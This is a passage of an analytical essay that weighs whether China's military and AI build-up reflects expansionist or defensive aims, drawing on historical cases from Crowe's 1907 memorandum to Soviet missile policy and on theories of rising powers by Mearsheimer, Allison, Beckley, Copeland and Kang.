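The Foreign Office had to judge Germany's motives while the German fleet was still growing. Crowe finished his secret memorandum for the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, on 1 January 1907. He began with a recent crisis over Morocco. In 1904 the German chancellor had told parliament that Germany had nothing to fear from the Anglo-French agreement, including its terms on Morocco. A year later, while Russia was losing a war with Japan and could not help France, Germany used Morocco to threaten Paris. Crowe thought Germany wanted to break up the agreement, but the threat drew Britain and France closer together.

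Crowe argued that a state that rules the sea is a neighbour of every country with a coast, so other countries will eventually combine against it unless it protects what they value most. He thought they valued their independence first and free trade second. Britain therefore had to oppose any state trying to dominate the others, and he asked whether Germany was such a state.

Crowe offered two explanations of German conduct, which can be called design and drift. In the first, Germany was deliberately seeking to dominate Europe and the seas, which would eventually threaten Britain's existence. In the second, Germany had no clear plan. Its quarrels came from confused statesmanship, an erratic Kaiser and a habit of bullying that Bismarck's successors had copied without his purpose. It spread its trade and influence wherever it could, and left open whether it would later gain more territory.

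The main evidence that Germany had a deliberate plan was Prussia's past and Germany's persistence in building its navy. But Crowe observed that a government planning to destroy British power would have been very careful to keep Britain friendly until it was ready, and Germany had done the opposite for twenty years. This argument also applies to some extent to China, whose coast guard operations and trade punishments antagonise the neighbours it would most need to keep neutral. It is only moderate evidence against expansionist aims, because an expansionist government can be clumsy.

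Crowe partly anticipated the odds rule. He noted that governments rarely announce designs on their neighbours, so neither silence nor friendly assurances could show whether such designs existed. He also wrote that Germany would be wise to build as powerful a navy as it could afford under either explanation. If so, the navy had a likelihood ratio of about 1, although a few pages earlier he had written that it seemed to support design.

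Crowe concluded that Britain did not have to decide. Drift could turn into design at any stage, and a Germany that reached a dominant position by accident would be as dangerous as one that had planned it. He thought the same policy would suit both cases:

- Britain should not try to make Germany weak, because France and Russia might then become too strong.
- It should accept the growth of German trade, shipping and harbours wherever that did not harm Britain or countries to which Britain had treaty obligations.
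- It should not tell Germany how many ships to build, but should show that it would lay down two for every German one.
- It should stop making concessions without getting something in return, a habit he compared to paying a blackmailer.

His precedent for firmness was Britain's treatment of France. In 1898 Britain had refused to give way at Fashoda on the Upper Nile, and six years later the two countries settled their disputes.

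Grey called Crowe's memorandum "most valuable" and sent it to the prime minister and four other ministers. Lord Fitzmaurice, Grey's junior minister, wondered whether Crowe had given enough weight to the Kaiser. He compared him to a cat in a cupboard who "may jump out anywhere", and thought a change of ruler and chancellor would transform the situation at once. Analysts judging China's aims face the same difficulty because so much depends on Xi.

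Sanderson, who had retired the year before, replied on 21 February. He disputed Crowe's account of many incidents and objected that it read like an unbroken "record of black deeds". During the Boer War, for example, the British navy had seized three German mail ships, searched two of them thoroughly and found nothing. Sanderson thought Britain would have called this intolerable if another navy had done it to British ships.

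He also explained Germany's restlessness differently. The German Empire, he argued, was only 35 years old and felt constantly insecure between "two powerful, jealous and discontented neighbours". If acquiring territory was a sin, he thought, Germany's sins since 1871 were light compared with Britain's. To a foreigner who read British newspapers, he wrote, the British Empire must look like a giant sprawling over the globe "with gouty fingers and toes", which screamed whenever anyone came near. He concluded that "a great and growing nation cannot be repressed" and that Britain should consult Germany early, bargain hard and let it expand where no important British interest was at stake.

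Crowe complained in the margins that Sanderson had not named the occasions on which Germany had supposedly helped Britain, and he saw no sign yet of the sensible public opinion that Sanderson expected to restrain Berlin. But he agreed with most of Sanderson's closing advice and wrote that he had said practically the same himself. The two men disagreed much more about Germany's past than about what Britain should do next, which gives some support to Crowe's claim that a government can act without settling the question of motive.

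The weak point in Crowe's argument is that both of his explanations, design and drift, describe an expanding Germany. He did not properly consider that Germany might be arming out of fear, which is close to what Sanderson suggested. If it was, Britain might have confirmed that fear by building two ships for every German one. Crowe saw part of this danger, warning that trying to dictate the size of the German fleet would encourage Berlin to keep building. The Foreign Office printed his memorandum for confidential circulation at once but did not print Sanderson's reply until September 1908.

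Archival evidence has not fully settled whether Germany went to war in 1914 for expansionist aims or adopted them once it was fighting, and historians still dispute the question. In September 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, drew up war aims that included annexations and control over Belgium. When a German historian drew wide attention to them in 1961, they seemed to prove that Germany had planned a war of expansion, but Bethmann Hollweg had approved them about five weeks after the war began.

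### Japan: fear and conquest together

In 1931 Japan claimed special rights in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, where it had held a railway and a leased port since defeating Russia in 1905. On 18 September Japanese officers blew up a section of the Japanese railway, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to overrun the region. The government in Tokyo had not ordered this but went along with it. It presented Manchuria as a shield against the Soviet Union and a source of coal, iron and food. When the League of Nations refused to recognise the state Japan had set up there, Japan left the League.

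Japan had accepted limits on its navy in 1922, when it agreed to build three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each built. The agreement gave Japan considerable safety, because the American fleet had two oceans to cover and would have to cross the Pacific to attack. Many Japanese admirals nevertheless thought the ratio humiliating and dangerous. Tokyo gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and walked out of talks on a new one in January 1936 after the other powers refused it equality. Japan's withdrawal freed the much richer United States to build without limit. In 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the American navy by about 70 per cent, so Japan could expect its position to worsen every year.

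Full-scale war with China began in July 1937, and Japan could not win it. In September 1940 its troops entered northern French Indochina, partly to cut China's supply routes. In July 1941 they occupied the south, which brought them within reach of the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

Washington responded by freezing Japanese assets, and by August this had become a complete oil embargo in practice. The United States had been supplying about four-fifths of Japan's oil. Japan had reserves for about two years at most, and less if it fought a major naval war. In October Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told his colleagues that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. If Japan was going to fight, every month of waiting reduced its chances. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began invading South-East Asia in December.

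The records of the leadership's meetings in 1941 show real fear. Ministers and officers talked of slow strangulation, and several doubted that Japan could win a long war. But the same records show that they refused to abandon their war of conquest in China to end the embargo. One of Japan's final proposals would have kept troops in parts of China for about another 25 years. The embargo made Japan's fear much worse, but the fear grew out of that war.

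Many Japanese officers thought their country could be secure only if it owned the raw materials for a long war. Japan was nevertheless expansionist in the ordinary sense, and its expansion created much of the danger it then used to justify expanding further.

Like Japan then, China depends on imported oil, much of which arrives by sea, and faces American controls, now on chips, that are meant to hold back a rival over time. But chips, unlike oil, are not used up when they are used, so the controls put less pressure on Beijing to act by a certain date. The PLA is also under much tighter political control than the Japanese army was, which makes a war started by junior officers less likely.

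### Nazi Germany and the occupation of Prague

Before March 1939 Adolf Hitler could present each of his demands as a limited claim. The peace treaty of 1919 had restricted Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having an air force. Hitler announced conscription and an air force in 1935, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. He argued that Germans had the same right as other peoples to arm themselves and live in one state.

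At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia with about three million German speakers. A few days earlier, Hitler had said that this was his last territorial claim in Europe and that he wanted no Czechs.

On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, and Hitler turned the Czech lands into a protectorate. He had usually justified expansion as uniting ethnic Germans, but most people there were Czech. The occupation was also hard to explain as defence, because Czechoslovakia had lost its border fortifications under the Munich agreement and could not have threatened Germany. Hitler gained Czech tanks, arms factories and gold, which would be useful in a larger war.

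Suppose an analyst had begun that week thinking limited claims and open-ended expansion equally likely. She might have put the probability of such an occupation at 0.02 if Hitler's claims were limited and at 0.5 if they were not. Because the occupation was 25 times as likely in the second case, the news would have raised her estimate for open-ended expansion from 50 to 96 per cent. News of another thousand German tanks would have raised it far less. The British government seems to have reasoned similarly, and on 31 March it promised to support Poland if Germany threatened Polish independence.

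Captured German records confirmed the inference. In November 1937 Hitler told his military chiefs that Germany needed more living space and would have to take it by force, according to an account by an adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach. Three weeks after Munich, Hitler ordered the armed forces to prepare to eliminate the rest of Czechoslovakia. He had also written openly in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s about taking land in Russia and its neighbouring states. Chinese leaders have published nothing comparable about land beyond their existing claims.

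Prague was very strong evidence, but it arrived late. By then Germany had rearmed, absorbed Austria and gained the Czech border defences without fighting.

### The Soviet Union: estimates and interviews

American analysts argued for decades about why the Soviet Union was building so many weapons. After the Cold War, some of the people who had built them agreed to explain why.

Soviet leaders claimed that socialism would triumph everywhere, and they kept control of Eastern Europe by force, sending troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. They said their missiles were protection against an American attack. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence projected that Moscow would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy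 campaigned in 1960 on the supposed "missile gap". Satellite photographs then showed that the gap did not exist, and in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that there were 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. The real number was lower. Khrushchev had been exaggerating to hide his weakness, which is a reason to be careful about judging China's strength from parades and televised drone swarms.

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had built the missiles, and the debate was now about what they were for. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let outside experts challenge the official estimates. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the group known as Team B, which examined Soviet aims. It had at most twelve weeks to study the classified evidence and write its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976).

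Pipes and his colleagues concluded that Soviet leaders were "first and foremost offensively rather than defensively minded", sought global hegemony and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. They accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, and of judging each weapon separately rather than as one of several means to a single purpose. Both warnings are fair, but Pipes and his colleagues also acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the intelligence agencies did.

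Team B's treatment of submarines shows how this could distort a judgement. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on research into finding American missile submarines by methods other than sound, but no such system had appeared. Team B found its absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that American intelligence had missed. This reverses the odds rule, because looking for a system and not finding it should make its existence at least slightly less likely. An analyst who sees large budgets for Chinese military AI and no working product can easily make the same error by assuming that the product is secret.

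The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) concluded that the choice of Team B's members had predetermined the result. The senators accepted some of Team B's technical criticisms and faulted the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known experts. Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, describing the exercise as little more than cover for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate.

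John Hines, an American Army officer who had worked as a Soviet specialist in Washington, later put the disputed questions to Soviet generals, weapons designers and Party officials in interviews that began in 1990. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) reported the results in a study for the Pentagon, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, and Hines (1995) used the same interviews in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*.

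Interviews with former Soviet officials suggest that Team B was right that the Soviet Union sought superiority but mostly wrong about why. Soviet planners thought the nuclear balance was unstable and would be safe only if it tilted in their favour. They did not expect to win a nuclear war in any meaningful sense. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study found that the country could not win one even if it struck first. During a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press the launch button and asked his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise.

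Nearly all the interviewees believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. They had seen satellite photographs of American missile silos that were lightly protected and close together, and concluded that the missiles would not survive an attack and must be meant for starting one. Moscow was also reading aggressive motives into hardware. Its fear had some basis, though, because American war plans included an option to strike first if Washington had clear warning that a Soviet attack was coming.

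Kania finds that the PLA wants to overtake the United States in military AI. This is weaker evidence of expansionist aims than it looks, since Soviet planners also sought superiority, largely because they felt unsafe.

Hines also concluded that the arms industry was responsible for much of the Soviet arsenal's size. One factory director asked Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, to take a few dozen extra missiles, saying he had no other way to feed his workers, and Ustinov agreed. In 1969 Soviet leaders had to choose between two competing missile designs and built both. At one point the country had up to 12 types of intercontinental missile in service. American analysts often explained such numbers as preparation for particular kinds of war. Chinese officials who subsidise companies to find military uses for their products may be creating a similar surplus of AI projects, though Xi has a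 firmer grip on his government than the ailing Brezhnev had on his.

The interviewees were old men who may have misremembered events or defended their former institutions. Hines could not check their accounts against Soviet files because most of those after 1963 remained closed. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the research, was not persuaded that industry had decided the size of the missile force. Hines also found that American analysts had erred in both directions, since some had wrongly believed that Moscow accepted parity. He acknowledged his own error in the early 1980s, when he overstated the Soviet army's readiness to attack with conventional weapons while trying to counter the idea that it would use nuclear weapons casually.

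The interviews were also mainly about nuclear forces, so they do not show that the Soviet Union was a defensive power. It invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and its planners saw influence in Europe as part of the security they wanted. A government can hold an empire by force and still build its missiles mainly out of fear. China may likewise have different motives for different parts of its military AI.

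### China beside the earlier cases

These cases are a limited guide to China, partly because no government before 1945 had to consider nuclear retaliation. Bismarck could risk a war with France because defeat might have meant losing provinces, whereas a war between China and the United States could destroy cities in both countries. The nuclear risk makes a series of large wars less attractive, though it could also deter other countries from stopping a smaller conquest, such as that of Taiwan.

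Trade is a weaker restraint. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1914 and went to war anyway. China trades heavily with the United States and with most of the countries it might fight, so a war would be very expensive. But the Japanese case suggests that dependence on trade can make a government go to war sooner if it expects its rivals to cut it off.

China's long peace is more informative. China has had border clashes and fights over islands, but no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, whereas Prussia fought three major wars in seven years. China was weak for much of this period, so it might have avoided war even if it had expansionist aims. An analyst might therefore put the probability of such a long peace at 60 per cent if China is expansionist and 90 per cent if it is not. If she had started with a 50 per cent probability that China is expansionist,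 she would lower it to 40 per cent.

China's equivalent of Germany's 1939 occupation of Prague would be to seize and keep territory that lay outside all its official claims and posed no threat to it. Luzon and Okinawa would both qualify. Control without annexation could also count, for example if Beijing forced a neighbour with no territorial dispute to accept Chinese troops. An invasion of Taiwan, however terrible, would not be equivalent. Beijing has openly claimed the island since 1949, so even a state that wanted only the territory it claims might invade it.

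Nothing China has done so far meets this standard. Its newer claims in Bhutan come closest, but they are very small. In 2020 Beijing imposed a security law on Hong Kong, which Britain regarded as a breach of the treaty that returned the city to China. The law is a reason to doubt Chinese promises of autonomy to Taiwan, but it is not evidence of expansion, because Hong Kong already belonged to China.

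| Case | What the archives showed about motive | Likeness to China | Difference from China | Event that would make the comparison closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1862–1890 | A planned but limited claim, and a real fear of coalitions afterwards | Long-standing claims that leaders present as national unification | Prussia fought three wars in seven years; China has fought no major war since 1979 | China takes Taiwan and then makes no new claims |
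| Germany, 1898–1914 | A fleet meant to deter Britain and to win concessions; historians still dispute the wider aims | Forces meant to make a stronger navy stay away | Nuclear weapons make a general war far more dangerous; China's main claims are more specific | Beijing offers arms limits only if Washington promises to stay out of a war over Taiwan |
| Japan, 1931–1941 | Fear of strangulation, together with a refusal to give up conquests | Dependence on imported oil and fear of foreign pressure | The Party controls the PLA tightly, and China is not fighting a long war abroad | China attacks a neighbour because an embargo is running down its supplies |
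| Nazi Germany, 1933–1939 | Open-ended conquest, planned before the limited claims were satisfied | Talk of national humiliation and lost territory | Chinese leaders have published no programme of conquest beyond their claims | **China's Prague:** it occupies land outside all its official claims, such as Luzon |
| Soviet Union, 1957–1985 | Superiority sought largely for safety, with industry adding to the numbers | Fear of an American first strike, and state-backed companies that supply more than the forces need | China trades far more with its rivals and does not station armies in a bloc of allied states | Internal papers show that fear or industry, not war plans, decided how much military AI China bought |

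## Testing general rules about rising powers against China

Prussia stopped expanding and Nazi Germany did not, so an analyst who reasons from single cases can find a precedent for almost any forecast about China. Several political scientists have instead looked for rules that hold across many rising powers. With a reliable rule, the analyst could decide how worried to be before examining China's purchases or speeches.

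### Mearsheimer and the search for dominance

John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago argues in his theory of offensive realism that any state strong enough will try to dominate its region, whatever its government or ideals. According to reading notes from MIT, he assumes that no authority stands above states to protect them, that every great power has some means of attack, and that no state can be sure what another intends. He also assumes that states want above all to survive and pursue survival rationally. He concludes that the safest position is to be so strong that other states' intentions hardly matter. Because oceans make it too hard to rule the whole world, he argues, a great power tries to dominate its own region and stop rivals from dominating theirs.

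In The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, Mearsheimer predicts that if China keeps growing, it will try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere. He expects Washington to go to enormous lengths to stop it, with help from most of China's neighbours, including India, Japan and Vietnam. The United States is his model because it spread across a continent in the nineteenth century while thinking of itself as peace-loving, then used the Monroe Doctrine to keep European powers out. He thinks some Caribbean islands would probably have joined the Union too if the northern states had not objected to gaining more slave states.

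Defensive realists, including Jervis and the American theorist Kenneth Waltz, also think fear drives states, but they believe a state can be safe well short of dominance. A state that keeps expanding frightens others into joining forces against it and usually ends up worse off. Like state B's missiles in the earlier port example, allies who helped a victim would lower the attacker's chance of success and raise its losses. A government that wanted safety would see this and hold back.

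Mearsheimer himself expects such a coalition, so a rational Chinese leader should expect it too. According to *The Best Defense*, a review of his book in The National Interest, he answers that states do not always bid for dominance, and that those without a good chance of success protect what they have. This makes the theory hard to test, because it fits both a China that attacks and a China that waits.

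China's record gives mixed support to the rule that rising powers expand. The political scientist Xiaoting Li cites M. Taylor Fravel, who doubts that great powers are inclined to expand and points to Beijing's frequent compromises over territory. Mearsheimer could reply that China was weak when it made most of them.

If Mearsheimer is right, it hardly matters whether China's aims are expansionist or defensive. The two readings differ on whether China's leaders would want more if they felt safe, but on his theory no great power feels safe until it dominates its region. A frightened China and a greedy one would then buy the same weapons and make the same bid for control. The evidence would be equally likely under either reading, so an analyst might as well study only China's strength. The difference would appear only after China dominated its region, including Japan and the Philippines, when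 a frightened power should be content and a greedy one might want more.

Mearsheimer's theory is simple, but it ignores everything except power. *Addressing the China Challenge*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, makes this criticism of both Mearsheimer and Graham Allison, another influential writer on rising powers. *What China Will Want* (Legro, 2007) argues that power matters, but its effect depends on the doctrines leaders use to justify their actions, and those doctrines can change. Germany's change of course after Bismarck is a good example, although Mearsheimer could object that Germany had also become stronger.

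### Allison's sixteen cases

Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, uses the term Thucydides Trap for the recurring danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The name comes from the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's Harvard project, lists 16 such rivalries since the late fifteenth century, 12 of which ended in war. Allison wrote in *The Atlantic* that, judging by this record, war between the United States and China was more likely than not.

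Toje (2018), in *Will China's Rise Be Peaceful?*, recalls that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told an audience in Washington in 2013 that 11 of 15 rivalries between rising and established powers had led to confrontation and war.

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team chose rivalries that leading historians describe as contests between rising and ruling powers, and followed *The New Cambridge Modern History* where the historians disagreed. A conflict counted as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The team argued that selection bias could not arise because they had tried to include every case, not a sample.

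That defence depends on the list being complete, and nobody can check this without a firm rule for what counts as "rising" or "ruling". Researchers at New York University who re-examined the project found that it formally defined neither term. Historians also write more about rivalries that led to war, so rivalries that faded quietly are easier to miss. Richard Hanania, an American writer who favours a smaller American role abroad, points out in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that China overtook Japan and Russia in economic output without war. Adding five peaceful cases of this kind would cut the share that ended in war from 75 per cent to 57.

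The cases are not independent either, because the file lists parts of one long struggle for Europe as separate cases. The Habsburg dynasty appears in three of the first four. Its opponents in two of these, France and the Ottoman Empire, were allied against the same emperor, Charles V.

The more serious problem for judging China's motives is that Allison counted wars, and a war does not show that the rising power was expansionist. In the case of France and the Habsburgs, France was the ruling power, and it pushed its allies to invade Habsburg lands because it feared encirclement. Sweden's King Gustavus Adolphus invaded Germany in 1630, saying that the Habsburgs were closing in on him. He was alarmed by a Habsburg general's planned Baltic fleet, which the general had meant to be defensive. The king's aims then grew as he won. Even with the archives open, an analyst would struggle to classify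 several of these cases as "expansionist" or "defensive".

DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XII-2*, discuss a critique of Allison by the political scientist Steve Chan. One reviewer, Jack Levy, agrees with Chan that a shift in power is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but adds that it could still make war much more likely. Levy also explains the older power transition theory, in which a rising state fights only if it is dissatisfied with the existing order. On this theory, the United States overtook Britain peacefully because it broadly liked the order Britain had built. Scholars have not agreed on how to measure dissatisfaction. To apply the theory to China, an analyst must first decide whether Beijing is dissatisfied, which is much of what she is trying to find out.

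Even the founding example is disputed, because some scholars deny that Athens was growing stronger (Defense Priorities, 2022). Toje observes that all the wars on Allison's list predate nuclear weapons. Of the 14 rivalries from that period, 12 ended in war. The two since then, between the United States and the Soviet Union and between a reunited Germany and its western neighbours, ended without war, but two cases are far too few to prove that nuclear weapons made the difference.

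Allison has sensibly conceded that his case file is too small to support claims about laws or regularities, but this is hard to reconcile with his forecast in *The Atlantic*.

### Beckley and the end of a boom

In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, Michael Beckley (2023) of Tufts University argues that the greatest danger comes when a country's rise falters. In his account, a long boom gives a state the means to challenge others, and a long slowdown then gives it a reason to hurry, because leaders who expect to be weaker in ten years may act before their chance disappears. Reform at home would hurt the officials and companies that keep these leaders in power, so they look abroad for markets and resources.

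Beckley's earlier paper, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, examines great powers over the past 150 years whose economies grew by at least 3.5 per cent a year for a decade, and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. He found nearly a dozen, and in his account none quietly accepted slower growth. After its slump in the late nineteenth century, the United States fought Spain and annexed territory. Russia sent 170,000 troops into parts of Korea and Manchuria. Germany and Japan turned to conquest between the world wars, and Vladimir Putin's Russia annexed Crimea after the 2008 financial crisis ended its boom.

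The result depends on a broad definition of expansion. Beckley also counts Japan in the 1970s, which bought foreign companies and property and patrolled sea lanes up to 1,000 miles from its coast. By that standard, it is hard to imagine a great power that doesn't expand. The five most violent cases make up fewer than half the total: imperial Russia, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and today's Russia. Beckley says that in all five, the state dominated the economy and foreign markets were closing.

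Beckley's study of rising powers whose growth slowed leaves out countries that kept growing. Prussia fought the three wars of German unification during an industrial boom, and Britain gained much of its empire while its economy was expanding. If fast-growing powers expand about as often as slowing ones, a slowdown is not evidence that a country will expand. Beckley partly answers this by comparing what each country did before and after its slowdown. But Hitler wrote about taking land in the east before the Great Depression, so the Depression may have helped him gain power without giving him that aim.

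It is also unclear whether China has peaked. The China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* warns against building a strategy on the idea. Beckley notes that growth fell from 15 per cent in 2007 to 6 per cent in 2019, but his threshold applies to ten-year averages. By China's official figures, growth averaged about 9.6 per cent for 2006 to 2015 and 5.5 per cent for 2016 to 2025, a fall of a little over 40 per cent. That is just short of the threshold, but China would pass it if true growth has been well below the official rate, as many economists believe.

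This year's figures show a weak domestic economy and very strong exports. *China's economy grows 4.5 percent, beating expectations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Beijing set its lowest growth target in decades, 4.5 to 5 per cent. Property investment fell by 20.6 per cent in the first nine months, according to *China GDP Growth Beats Estimates At 4.5% In Jul-Sep Quarter* (Free Press Journal, 2026). *China's economy grew 4.5% in Q3* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that over the same period retail sales grew by only 1.1 per cent, while exports rose by 16.4 per cent and high-tech manufacturing by 14.3 per cent. China had a trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025 and is on course for a larger one this year.

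China has one of the two features that Beckley links to violence. The state dominates its economy, but foreign markets remain open enough for record exports despite high American tariffs. In its access to markets, China looks more like Japan in the 1970s than in the 1930s. This could change, since its trade surplus is annoying Europe as well as Washington, and China agreed in October to limit its exports of hybrid cars to the European Union.

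Beckley still considers China a massive threat. He told Tufts Now (2026) in April that it fits the pattern "extremely well", though he doubts its strength in a major crisis. He also mentioned studies suggesting that ageing, indebted societies are less willing to fight, and China is ageing fast.

Military AI suits a peaking power well, because Beijing hopes the same subsidies will revive growth and strengthen the PLA. But a government that only wanted growth would also subsidise AI. If the Party seized territory to revive the economy and quieten its critics, it would be acting out of fear, but not fear of foreign attack, so the expansionist reading would fit better than the defensive one.

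### Copeland and the fear of being cut off

In *When Trade Leads to War*, Dale Copeland (2022) of the University of Virginia argues that a state that depends on foreign goods will stay peaceful while its leaders expect to keep getting them, and may fight if they expect others to cut it off.

In an invented case, a country's leaders value peace with full trade at 100, peace without trade at 40, and war at 60. If they think trade has a 90 per cent chance of continuing, peace is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, and they stay at peace. If they think the chance is 20 per cent, peace is worth 52, less than war, and they fight. They choose war whenever they put the chance below one in three. The country's army, government and dependence on imports are the same in both cases.

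Copeland's main example is Japan, which was fairly moderate in the 1920s and turned to conquest after American tariffs in 1930 devastated its trade. He estimates in Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025) that by 1941 the oil restrictions were making Japan decline by about 20 per cent a year. He accepts that Japan's conquests and the American restrictions each provoked more of the other, which makes it hard to say how much of the war to blame on trade.

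In August 2022 he compared Japan's need for oil with China's need for advanced chips made in Taiwan. He warned that Chinese officials might decide to take the island if they suspected that Washington might cut off those chips. Two months later Washington restricted China's access to the most advanced chips. More than four years later, China has not attacked, and the differences between the two cases help to explain why.

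| | Oil embargo on Japan, 1941 | Chip controls on China, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington withheld | About four-fifths of Japan's oil supply; Britain and the Dutch joined in | The most advanced chips and the machines that make them; the Dutch, who build the key machines, joined in |
| Other trade | Almost all of it stopped | Most of it continues |
| Time pressure | Japan had oil for two years at most | Chips already in China keep working, and Chinese firms make weaker substitutes |
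| What the target could withhold in return | Little beyond silk | Rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs |
| What conquest would bring | Oilfields that Japan could repair and run | Factories that a war might destroy and that need foreign machines and parts |

The continuing trade was deliberate. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the Biden administration described its policy as a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict controls on a few military technologies and open trade in the rest.

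China's ability to retaliate may matter even more. *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025) describes how Beijing sharply cut its exports of critical minerals in 2025 and forced Washington to bargain over controls it had called non-negotiable. In October that year Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce in their trade war, which Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* counts as part of the same change. Japan's leaders had no such success in 1941. A Chinese leader who had won concessions this way would have good reason to expect to win more, although the US is still expanding its controls and last month issued a rule on overseas data centres.

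Copeland now supports continued restrictions on the best chips. He thinks an attack on Taiwan is very unlikely, because a complete break in trade could cost China 15 to 17 per cent of its economy and its leaders know this. His theory is more persuasive about the timing of an attack than about China's aims. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before anyone made advanced chips there, so fear of losing access to the chips cannot be the source of the claim, though it could affect when China acted on it.

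The theory is also hard to apply while events are under way. Copeland measures leaders' expectations by reading records of what they told one another. He can do this for Japan, but the equivalent Chinese records are closed.

### Kang and East Asia's own past

David Kang, whose study of Chinese statements found limited aims, thinks theorists of rising powers have drawn too much on Europe. In a ChinaTalk interview about *Beyond Power Transitions*, his book with Xinru Ma, he argues that China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam seldom took territory from one another once each had a settled government. China and Vietnam first negotiated their border in 1084, and he says it still runs in the same place. Most Chinese dynasties collapsed because of rebellion or decay at home, not because a rising neighbour defeated them.

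Kang thinks this was because the four countries shared a written language, similar bureaucracies and an understanding of how unequal states should treat one another. Smaller states acknowledged China's higher rank, and China recognised their rulers and mostly left them alone. He has found almost no discussion of annexing Vietnam in the Qing court records. When rival Vietnamese factions appealed to Beijing, officials mainly debated which one to recognise.

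There are serious counter-examples. China's Sui dynasty attacked Korea several times around the year 600. The Ming dynasty annexed Vietnam in 1407 and held it for 20 years. In 1592 Japan invaded Korea on its way to attack China, with 300,000 troops by Kang's estimate. The Mongols conquered all of China in the thirteenth century, though Kang says they stood outside the shared culture and that the Song dynasty's own mistakes let them in.

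Kang's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, raised the stronger objection that China absorbed Tibet, Xinjiang and the kingdoms of Yunnan, which were once independent. Korea and Vietnam may look like proof of Chinese restraint partly because they are the neighbours that survived. Schneider also suggested that peace depended on China being vastly stronger than everyone else, and Kang agreed that the region had a single dominant power. The region no longer has one, because American forces are there too.

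More recent history gives Kang some support. Communist China fought in Korea from 1950 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but withdrew from both. It did seize the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974, but it already claimed them.

If Kang is right, China is less likely to attack Luzon, which is part of a state that Beijing recognises. His argument is much less reassuring about Taiwan, because Beijing does not recognise it as a state and treats it as lost territory. Kang himself says the Song rulers were so determined to recover 16 lost prefectures in the north that they ignored the Mongol threat until it was too late.

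### What base rate to use

A base rate is how often something happens in comparable cases, and it gives an analyst a starting estimate before she looks at the evidence about one country. Allison's 75 per cent measures how often rivalries ended in war, including wars that the ruling power started, so it is not a base rate for Chinese expansion. *Past Eras of Great Power Competition* (Lynch and Hoffman, 2020) surveys several other studies and finds that the vast majority of power transitions involved war, but these studies add little because they cover much of the same European history.

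Beckley's list is closer to the question. If about five of his 11 or so slowing powers turned to serious violence, the rate is about 45 per cent. That probably overstates the chance of open-ended expansion by China, because the list includes only countries whose growth had slowed sharply, most of the cases predate nuclear weapons, and some of the five may have had limited aims. Kang's cases suggest a much lower rate for attacks on recognised neighbours, but they come from a region where China had no equal. No list shows how often a state that became strong enough to satisfy its declared claims went on to take more, which is what an analyst of China most needs to know.

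An analyst can still test how much her starting point matters. If she began with equal belief in open-ended expansion, a limited claim and pure defence, the evidence of China's landing forces and unchanged claims would lower her belief in open-ended expansion to 27 per cent. If she began at 20 per cent for open-ended expansion and split the rest evenly, the same evidence would take her to 16 per cent. If she began at 50 per cent, she would end at 43. She would have to start above about 57 per cent to finish above 50, and none of these lists justifies starting that high.

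## Working out whether an AI arms race follows

The United States is building military AI too, so the two countries could end up in an arms race whatever China's motive is. China's motive would still affect whether American restraint could slow the race.

### Scholarly tests and current spending

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two countries at once, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic pressures. The two countries must also be roughly comparable in strength and make policy largely with each other in mind. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for unusually fast growth.

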